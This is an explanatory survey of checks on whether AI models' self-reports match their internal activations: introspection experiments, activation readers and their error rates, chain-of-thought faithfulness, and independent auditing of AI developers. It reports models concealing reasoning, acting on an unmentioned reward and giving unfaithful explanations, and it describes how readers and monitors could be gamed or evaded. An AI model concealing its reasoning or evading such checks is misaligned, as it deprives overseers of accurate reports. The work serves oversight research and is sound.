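The problem goes beyond sparse autoencoders. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could list its possible explanations. It had two middle layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. For each part, they then listed every consistent way to interpret its units as simple logical steps, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part, or about 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

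They also tried the reverse, starting with two possible methods for computing XOR and looking for each in the network. The standard test, which changes internal values and checks whether the output responds as predicted, indicated that the network was using both.

Larger networks had even more explanations, although training one network on several tasks reduced the number. All of these networks were tiny. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but say that someone would have to show why it disappears.

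### The case for stable features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between dictionaries is compatible with a single underlying set of features. In their theory, a dictionary that is too small finds the most common features, and larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. They compare this to vocabulary. A language with a word for "tree beside a pavement" but none for "tree" would be awkward to use, so languages tend to settle on words for the separate parts.

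Peng and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, only one efficient dictionary can describe a model's activations exactly. Any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features to describe the activations for some inputs. The main assumption, which the proof can't establish, is that the activations are sums of a few features.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 features had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, the largest with about 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew but returned at the largest sizes, as the theory predicts.

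If this also holds for models like Claude or GPT, auditors might be able to agree on a core of common features. But a feature for deception or for the suspicion of being tested would probably be rare in ordinary text, and rare features are the least stable.

### Judging a reader by its errors

An activation reader can be useful even if it isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues describe the practical view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what a model does. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features of a sparse autoencoder a "pragmatically useful decomposition". A doctor can rely on a blood test without believing it is the only correct description of the patient, provided the doctor knows how often the test is wrong. Researchers would have to measure an activation reader's error rate on cases where they already know the answer.

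The usual quality scores are a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much more common than others, four leading designs all captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%.

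Korznikov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parameters fixed at or near random values. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how easily their features could be interpreted, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the model uses.

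Researchers can also test a feature's label on new texts. One AI model writes the label from examples, and a second uses it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, caution that the result depends on the texts, both models, and how specific the label is meant to be. Their example is a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of words. A random sample of texts might mention neither, in which case the test couldn't reveal that the label is wrong. They also found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret than the rest, so an average over all features can make a reader look more reliable than it is.

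A probe's error rates also have to be very low if what it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive. Among a million answers, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one in ten of its warnings would be right. Its warnings could help people choose which answers to examine, but a warning would be weak evidence that any single answer was deceptive.

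As with audits, the developer could commit to both the model and the reader before an independent party draws the test cases. With 10,000 random cases, the measured error rate would very probably be within 2 percentage points of the true rate for cases of that kind. The developer could then prove that the same reader gave a certain score on a customer's prompt, and the customer would know roughly how reliable that score is. Someone would have to measure the error rate again after any further training.

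Researchers can easily collect sentences known to be true or false, but cases where a model is known to be hiding its reasoning are harder to find. Researchers usually have to instruct or train the model to hide it, and the result may differ from concealment that arises by itself. No inspection can currently rule out behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden in a model.

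## Can a model's report about itself be checked against its internals?

A model's description of its own reasoning is like a message that a relayer delivers without a Merkle proof. The description could still be useful if such descriptions were usually accurate.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. The model used two internal routes at once, one to estimate the sum and one to work out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. It had probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people who carry the 1.

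The researchers could recognise the mistake only because they had already traced the computation, which takes a lot of work. For most self-reports, nobody knows the right answer.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this problem by creating an internal state first and asking the model about it afterwards. In these experiments, first published in 2025, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers, $v$, that roughly stands for bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey also changed the activations $h$ at one layer to

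$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so reading it can't help the model answer.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also tested whether the injections simply pushed the model towards answering "yes", by using them with unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". They did not produce more "yes" answers.

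In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey regards only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. The model often also described how the thought felt, and it may have invented these descriptions.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in open models and traced it to post-training. Before post-training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. After post-training, the false alarms disappeared. The finished model detected 10.8% of fairly weak injections. This rose to 63.8% when the researchers disabled the part of its activations associated with refusing requests, although false alarms also rose, to 7.3%. They attribute this to post-training teaching models to deny having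 thoughts, which also suppresses some correct reports.

Detecting an injection and identifying it were largely separate processes in different layers. A model can therefore correctly report that something has changed but misidentify the change.

### A disturbance or a thought

A model might detect injections only because they make its activations unusual, without being able to identify what changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Even when the question offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish these trials from real injections.

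Singh and colleagues conclude that such experiments neither establish introspection in a strong sense nor rule it out. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which also changed internal states while keeping the visible text fixed, is more favourable to introspection. It argues that models process information about those states before they answer.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered different parts of each model's computation, ran matching sham trials with no alteration, and asked the model in both cases whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a model's response ranked a real change above a sham, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models scored about 0.5007. Gemma3-27B is larger than any of these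 models and was tested differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

However, a simple probe on the same activations distinguished real changes from shams with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tried it. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower when Ferrara had changed something. An auditor would have learned much more from reading the activations than from asking the model.

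A model that answers correctly may be using information that is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at layer 6. A probe identified the correct sentence 99.1% of the time for the first-layer disturbance.

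A probe located the disturbance 37.2% of the time even in an untrained model with random weights, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The way such networks pass numbers along is enough to leave a trace of the disturbance. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that a model may be able to report this trace without being able to report, for example, why it refused a request.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

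Philosophers call the special way people know their own minds "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel directly but others have to infer from your behaviour. If models had something similar, their self-reports would contain information that an outsider couldn't get from their text.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed testing this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature was high or low, then a different model makes the same judgment from the prompt and sentence alone. If the first model has privileged access to its own state, it should do better than the second. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts that the models' reports followed the style of the text, which any reader can see, whatever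 the actual temperature was.

Other results are more encouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed but describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour.

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published *Strangers to Themselves*, a broader test that included recent leading models. They measured behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools, and abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model how often it would do these things in various situations, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

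| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves with the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was thus no more informative than asking it about AI in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying how they themselves differed from other assistants. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points on average.

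These were predictions about future behaviour, and a model could get them wrong yet still describe its current state correctly. But a developer can't learn much by asking a model whether it would lie under pressure.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more text from the same model, though it looks like a record of the computation. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

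Researchers can test this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a mark next to one option in a multiple-choice question. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the same idea to mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B often said that a short program produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was actually 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names of the program's two settings, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the settings "a"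 and "b". Karvonen and colleagues also applied the method to models that reason in writing, and found cases of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures when a model's answer becomes settled. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before answering. At each token, they calculated how likely the model was to end with "yes" or "no". They considered the answer settled once one option had at least 88% of the probability and stayed ahead from then on.

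For the question about even sums, a reader could first see the answer after about 43 tokens on average, but the model had settled on it about 17 tokens earlier. The average gap ranged from 17 to 31 tokens across the four main versions of the task. Sometimes the model settled on a wrong answer and kept writing. Some of the text therefore came too late to have helped the model choose, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this makes the reasoning unfaithful, since a model can settle on an answer and then write down the steps that led to it.

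### Turning activations into words

If a model's own words are unreliable, an auditor can use a separate tool to read its activations. Two recent types of reader produce ordinary language. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of them, the activation oracle, as a lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about activations. An auditor could ask it whether the model expects a reward. To train an activation oracle, researchers need examples for which they already know what the activations contain.

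A natural language autoencoder doesn't need such examples. This is the kind of reader that Anthropic used to look for signs that Claude suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe its two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a list of activations $h$ into a short text $z$. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for making the error

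$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's result. To judge quality, the researchers compare this error with that of always guessing the average activations. If the average guess has an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The readers for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor's only input is the text, so the text must contain information about the activations, but it needn't be true. If a passage is about a Korean dynasty and the verbalizer names a king the passage never mentions, the name still helps the reconstructor find activations related to Korean history.

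Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these readers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in three families of open models, and proposed a different training method that limits the increase. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when the reader repeated them at several neighbouring tokens. These findings cover only claims about the text, and how often the reader is wrong about the model's reasoning remains unknown.

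The readers have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the reader's text suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

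In another experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reader's text did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the reader had detected information the model was using.

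Explaining ordinary behaviour is harder. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one led to the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into models.

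### The check in four links

An outsider who wants to check a self-report as a light client checks a payment would need four things:

1. The developer commits to the model's weights.
2. The developer proves that those weights produced certain activations from a stated input.
3. A reader that everyone agreed on beforehand, with a known error rate, turns the activations into a statement.
4. The outsider compares this statement with the model's own.

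Each link exists in some form in 2026, but nobody seems to have joined all four for any large model.

| Link | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Committed weights | Hashes and signatures for open models of any size | Public hashes for the strongest secret models |
| Proven activations | Sampled proofs for a model with 600 million weights; reruns by anyone who has the weights | A proof of one chosen activation in a large secret model |
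| Fixed reader | Trained readers for Claude and several open models | Error rates for most states an auditor cares about |
| Comparison | Tests on Claude Opus 4.6 for suspicion of being tested | A way to tell whether the reader or the model is wrong |

Existing proofs of answers are not enough for the second link. Song's method samples the computation, which works well for detecting a provider that used the wrong model. But the sample would probably miss a single false activation, which may be the one the reader relies on, so the proof would have to cover everything that fed into the chosen activations. Trusted hardware could sign the activations for a much larger model, but the reader would have to trust the chip maker and whoever controls the machine.

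For the third link, committing to the reader's files isn't enough, because the developer could still choose which activations to give it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested readers on versions of the open model Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The reader's output contained the word far more often when the activations came from the start of the model's answer than from anywhere else. For six of the words, the reader also did better with activations from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on. A developer who knew this could pick a token and layer where little would show up.

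The verbalizer also chooses its words partly at random, so a developer could run it a hundred times on the same activations and publish the most harmless description. To prevent this, the auditor would have to fix the layer in advance, choose the tokens after the developer has committed to the activations, and supply the random numbers.

The developer would then have to prove that it ran the reader correctly. For a probe on 5,000 activations, the computation to prove is 5,000 multiplications and a sum. A verbalizer is as large as the model it reads, so proving its text would be about as hard as proving an answer of the same length from the model itself. A less expressive reader, such as a probe, may therefore be more practical.

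Error rates are available for only a few states. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B look up facts with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a fact and didn't admit it. The reader's text wrongly indicated an invention in about 1% of transcripts that contained none. But the results varied so much between trained readers that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare designs.

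### What the reader's errors do to the result

Take a reader that detects an internal state in 90% of the runs where it is present and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. Say the state, perhaps an intention to mislead the user, is present in 1% of runs. Among 10,000 runs, 100 have the state and the reader flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of correct alarms is

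$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 0.15$$

so about 85% of alarms are false. If the model denied the intention in one of the flagged runs, the denial would more likely be true than the alarm, unless other evidence pointed the other way.

Cryptography doesn't change this figure. Perfect proofs for the first two links would show the outsider that the activations were genuine and that the agreed reader had flagged them, but the alarm would still have a 15% chance of being right. A lower false-alarm rate would raise that chance. At 1%, the reader would flag 99 runs by mistake, and nearly half of its alarms would be right.

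A second reader would help even more if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the original error rates, both would flag 81 of the 100 real cases and about 25 of the others, so about 77% of the cases they both flagged would be real. But two readers trained on similar data from the same model probably share many mistakes, just as bridge signers who get their data from one server can all be wrong at once.

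The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 9,415 runs the reader doesn't flag, 10 have the state, so the chance that a run has it falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This could reassure an auditor about ordinary runs, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to evade the reader.

The error rate also has to apply to the whole procedure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript as showing awareness of a test if the reader's text for any one token did. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of harmless transcripts would be marked. In practice, only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool were marked, and both were conversations about designing tests. But 50 transcripts are too few for a precise estimate.

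### Writing that carries evidence of a state

A different approach is to make the model's text itself carry evidence of what happened inside. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built a small demonstration in August 2026. The model receives four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and must pass through two internal states before it answers:

$$z_2 = (a + b + c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5 z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8$$

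Here "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, the model gets $z_2 = 4$, then $z_3 = 21 \bmod 16 = 5$, and answers 5. Belay then runs the same input again but replaces $z_2$ with 12. This gives $z_3 = 61 \bmod 16 = 13$, and since $13 \bmod 8 = 5$, the model still answers 5, so the two runs can't be distinguished by their answers alone.

To make them distinguishable, trusted software records the value of $z_2$ that the model used and protects the record with a secret key. Another program then writes a short report with a fixed meaning but 24 places where it can choose between interchangeable words, such as "here" or "now". Each value of $z_2$ makes a different set of words slightly more likely. A detector adds up the evidence from eight such reports to work out which value influenced their wording.

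Belay tested this on 128 public pairs of runs and 128 pairs set aside before training. The detector identified the right state in every pair, for both a simple network and a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Changing the internal state also changed the later computation as predicted, so the recorded value described a state that the network used.

The evidence is only as reliable as the recording software. If the developer controls that software, the developer can record $z_2 = 4$ when the model used 12, and the text will carry the false value. Belay's records also require the verifier to have the same secret key as the recorder, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. A digital signature would avoid this. Belay acknowledges that a separate record is simpler and stronger than the hidden pattern when it can be sent with the text.

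It is also unclear what the method would record in a real language model. Belay designed these networks so that every answer had to pass through $z_2$. When Belay trained a transformer only to give correct answers, the transformer learned to do so perfectly, but probes at 20 places in the network failed to find a usable version of $z_2$, and the best probe identified its value only 23.8% of the time. For a state like "intends to mislead the user", somebody would first have to locate it in the model and show that it affects the answer, which again requires finding a reliable reader.

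### Training the model to agree with the reader

If a model's reports about itself often contradict the reader of its internals, the developer might train the model to stop contradicting it, which could make the model more honest about itself. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have already trained models to report their reasoning, their objectives and how training changed their weights.

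But a model can also learn to copy the reader's mistakes. Suppose training makes the model's self-reports match the output of the reader from the example above in every run. The model would then report an intention to mislead in the 585 runs that the reader flags, and 495 of these reports would be false. It would report no such intention in the 10 runs the reader misses. The comparison in the fourth link would show perfect agreement, but the auditor would learn nothing from it, because the self-reports would only duplicate the reader's output.

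Training could also change the activations instead of the report. Very different activations can produce the same behaviour, so the model might still mislead users while the reader describes its state as harmless. The reader's error rate from before that training would then no longer apply.

A model can also avoid contradiction by being vague. Bazzani and Mossing at first rewarded their reader for accurate claims throughout its training. It made fewer false claims, but apparently because its descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. For example, it wrote of a "likely university setting" where it had previously named a type of event, a country and a club. Adding the reward only briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate with little of this vagueness. A model that had to match its reader could likewise describe its reasoning in terms too general to be wrong.

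When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on accurate records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. Rubin and colleagues cite work showing that accurate self-reports can rest on something that only correlates with the internal state, and that training on deliberate changes to the state reduces this problem.

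It is therefore safer to train a model's reports on facts that researchers can establish without the reader. Ferrara tested a model trained to report one kind of deliberate change to its activations. It correctly classified 100 real changes of that kind, which pushed the activations in directions not used in training, and 100 shams. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether changing a prompt would change their answer, and established the correct prediction by changing the prompt and running the model again. The models also improved on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. Neither method gives researchers the correct answer to a question like "Did you intend to mislead me?", so they would still have to rely on a reader for that.

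A developer could keep one reader out of training and use it only for audits, after measuring its error rate again on the finished model. This works only if someone else holds the reader and decides when to use it, because a developer with unlimited access could keep adjusting the model until the reader stopped flagging problems.

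## Who could act as independent validators?

Someone other than the developer has to hold the reader, choose the test questions and watch the cables in the data centre. On a blockchain, signatures from two thirds of the validators are good evidence because any of them could have noticed a fault in the block and refused to sign.

An outside checker of an AI developer would also have to see the evidence for itself, have enough skill to recognise a problem, and be free to refuse to sign. Ideally it would have something to lose if it signed a false statement, as many blockchain validators can lose their deposits. The main candidates are auditors that the developer hires, government institutes, rival developers, foreign states and the public.

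### What auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditors can check for themselves rather than accept on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditors see | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from several versions of a model, and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
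| 2 | Also samples of training logs, records of computing use, parts of the training data, and staff in several departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Also the weights and activations of all models, and the training data | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Also tamper-evident logs, samples of the hardware, and sites visited without warning | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

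In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could carry out the first level immediately and the second within months. They expected the third and fourth to take until 2027 at the earliest, even with large investments. These last two levels depend partly on cryptographic records of training and hardware attestations, so auditors would use such proofs alongside other evidence.

Most outside testing at that time did not go beyond the first level. Evaluators typically had a few days or weeks to send prompts through an interface that the developer gave them. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, activations, or even basic documents about how the developer trained the model. In the deepest pilots, they also got some of the model's written reasoning, a version of the model without its safety training, a few private documents and one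 interview with an employee.

Developers mostly decided how much to show outside evaluators. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate". An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show can refuse to sign, but often cannot tell whether there is reason to refuse.

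### Auditors that developers pay

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team overseeing the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

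These dates implement an accord from September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The December commitments are voluntary too, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published commitments gives an auditor the right to see weights, logs or training records, so each company can decide on this access in its contract.

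Critics disagree about whether auditors can be independent of a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm risked losing both fees if it objected to the accounts. AI evaluation involves much smaller sums, but the field is also small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 reports on new models. It found that the developers had done 68% of them internally and that some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

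The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* concludes that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, although they claim to be. It also argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from the companies. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks it could help if evaluators worked as ordinary businesses without a political mission, hired and directed by government institutes or civil society groups.

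Brundage and colleagues also want to explore audits paid for by insurers, by regulators or from an industry levy, but they don't yet recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and may soften a critical report to keep that access. Evaluators therefore probably need a legal right of access as well as separate funding.

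Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would get about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who go for drinks with staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them.

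Anthropic would also keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, though it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. One safeguard is to let an outsider read the full version. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

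### Government institutes and regulators

Government institutes could act as validators because they don't depend on fees from developers, and some have the necessary skills. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has at most about 50 staff. The British and US institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found safety problems that the companies then fixed.

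Their independence from politicians is less certain. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Trump administration has rejected many of the industry's own warnings about AI. An institute that answers to people who have already dismissed a risk may find it harder to report evidence of that risk.

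The rules and proposals in force or under discussion give outsiders very different kinds of access:

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever the company's contract with its auditor allows |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Early access to some models, for national security agencies |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Documents and incident reports from the developer |
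| EU AI Act | In force | Access to the model, at the European Commission's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in the US House | Evaluators inside the company during development |

The June order covers the models with the strongest hacking abilities. US agencies can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives them no authority to approve or block a release.

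California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to produce documents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties and must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, though they don't have to use any. Lawfare recounts that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

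*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the report finds that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, outsiders will mostly have to rely on developers' own accounts.

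The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts. These powers come closest to a validator's right to inspect and reject a block. However, Article 92 does not explicitly mention weights or training logs, and access through an interface alone would give the Commission no more information than a level-1 audit.

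The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January 2026.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work within their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Evaluators who are present during training could see a problem before the developer writes a report about it, but they would face the same social pressures as Amodei's evaluators.

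An audit requirement is not enough if its scope is too narrow. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that the law's narrow scope seems to have kept it from meaningfully changing employers' behavior. The paper also warns that a badly designed system can protect companies more than the people their products affect.

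### Rivals, foreign states and the public

Rival developers understand large models better than almost anyone else. Elon Musk, who runs one of the companies in the accord, has called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese firms to test each other's models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modelled on the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves.

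A competitor has a reason to look for faults in a rival's model. But all the companies would benefit from lenient standards, and a company that fails a rival's model can expect equally harsh testing from that rival. Approval from six developers that validate each other's models would therefore be less reassuring than approval from six unrelated validators. Developers would also be reluctant to show each other their weights or training methods.

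A foreign government is much less likely to do a developer a favour, especially if it is a rival of the developer's own country. But it may want to steal the model, or may refuse to approve an honest record for political reasons. Chinese law requires security assessments before certain data can leave the country, and US export controls can stop American companies from showing technology to foreigners. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. Ten governments and institutions, including Britain, Japan, the European Commission and the United States, belong to a network that carries out joint tests, but China is not a member.

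Cankaya's sealed room could avoid part of this problem for rival states because the verifier would receive only hashes and the results of the reruns. The states would still have to let each other install equipment in their data centres.

Members of the public can test a model without permission, and there are too many of them for a developer to pay or persuade. Because they use ordinary accounts, the developer can't easily give them a special version of the model. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, a project that regularly checks whether the model behind an interface has changed. But the public can't see a secret model's weights, activations or training data, and researchers who probe its safeguards may break the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for research done in good faith.

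| Candidate | Access to secret models | Independence from the developer | Competence | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | As the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | High, but few people | Loss of reputation |
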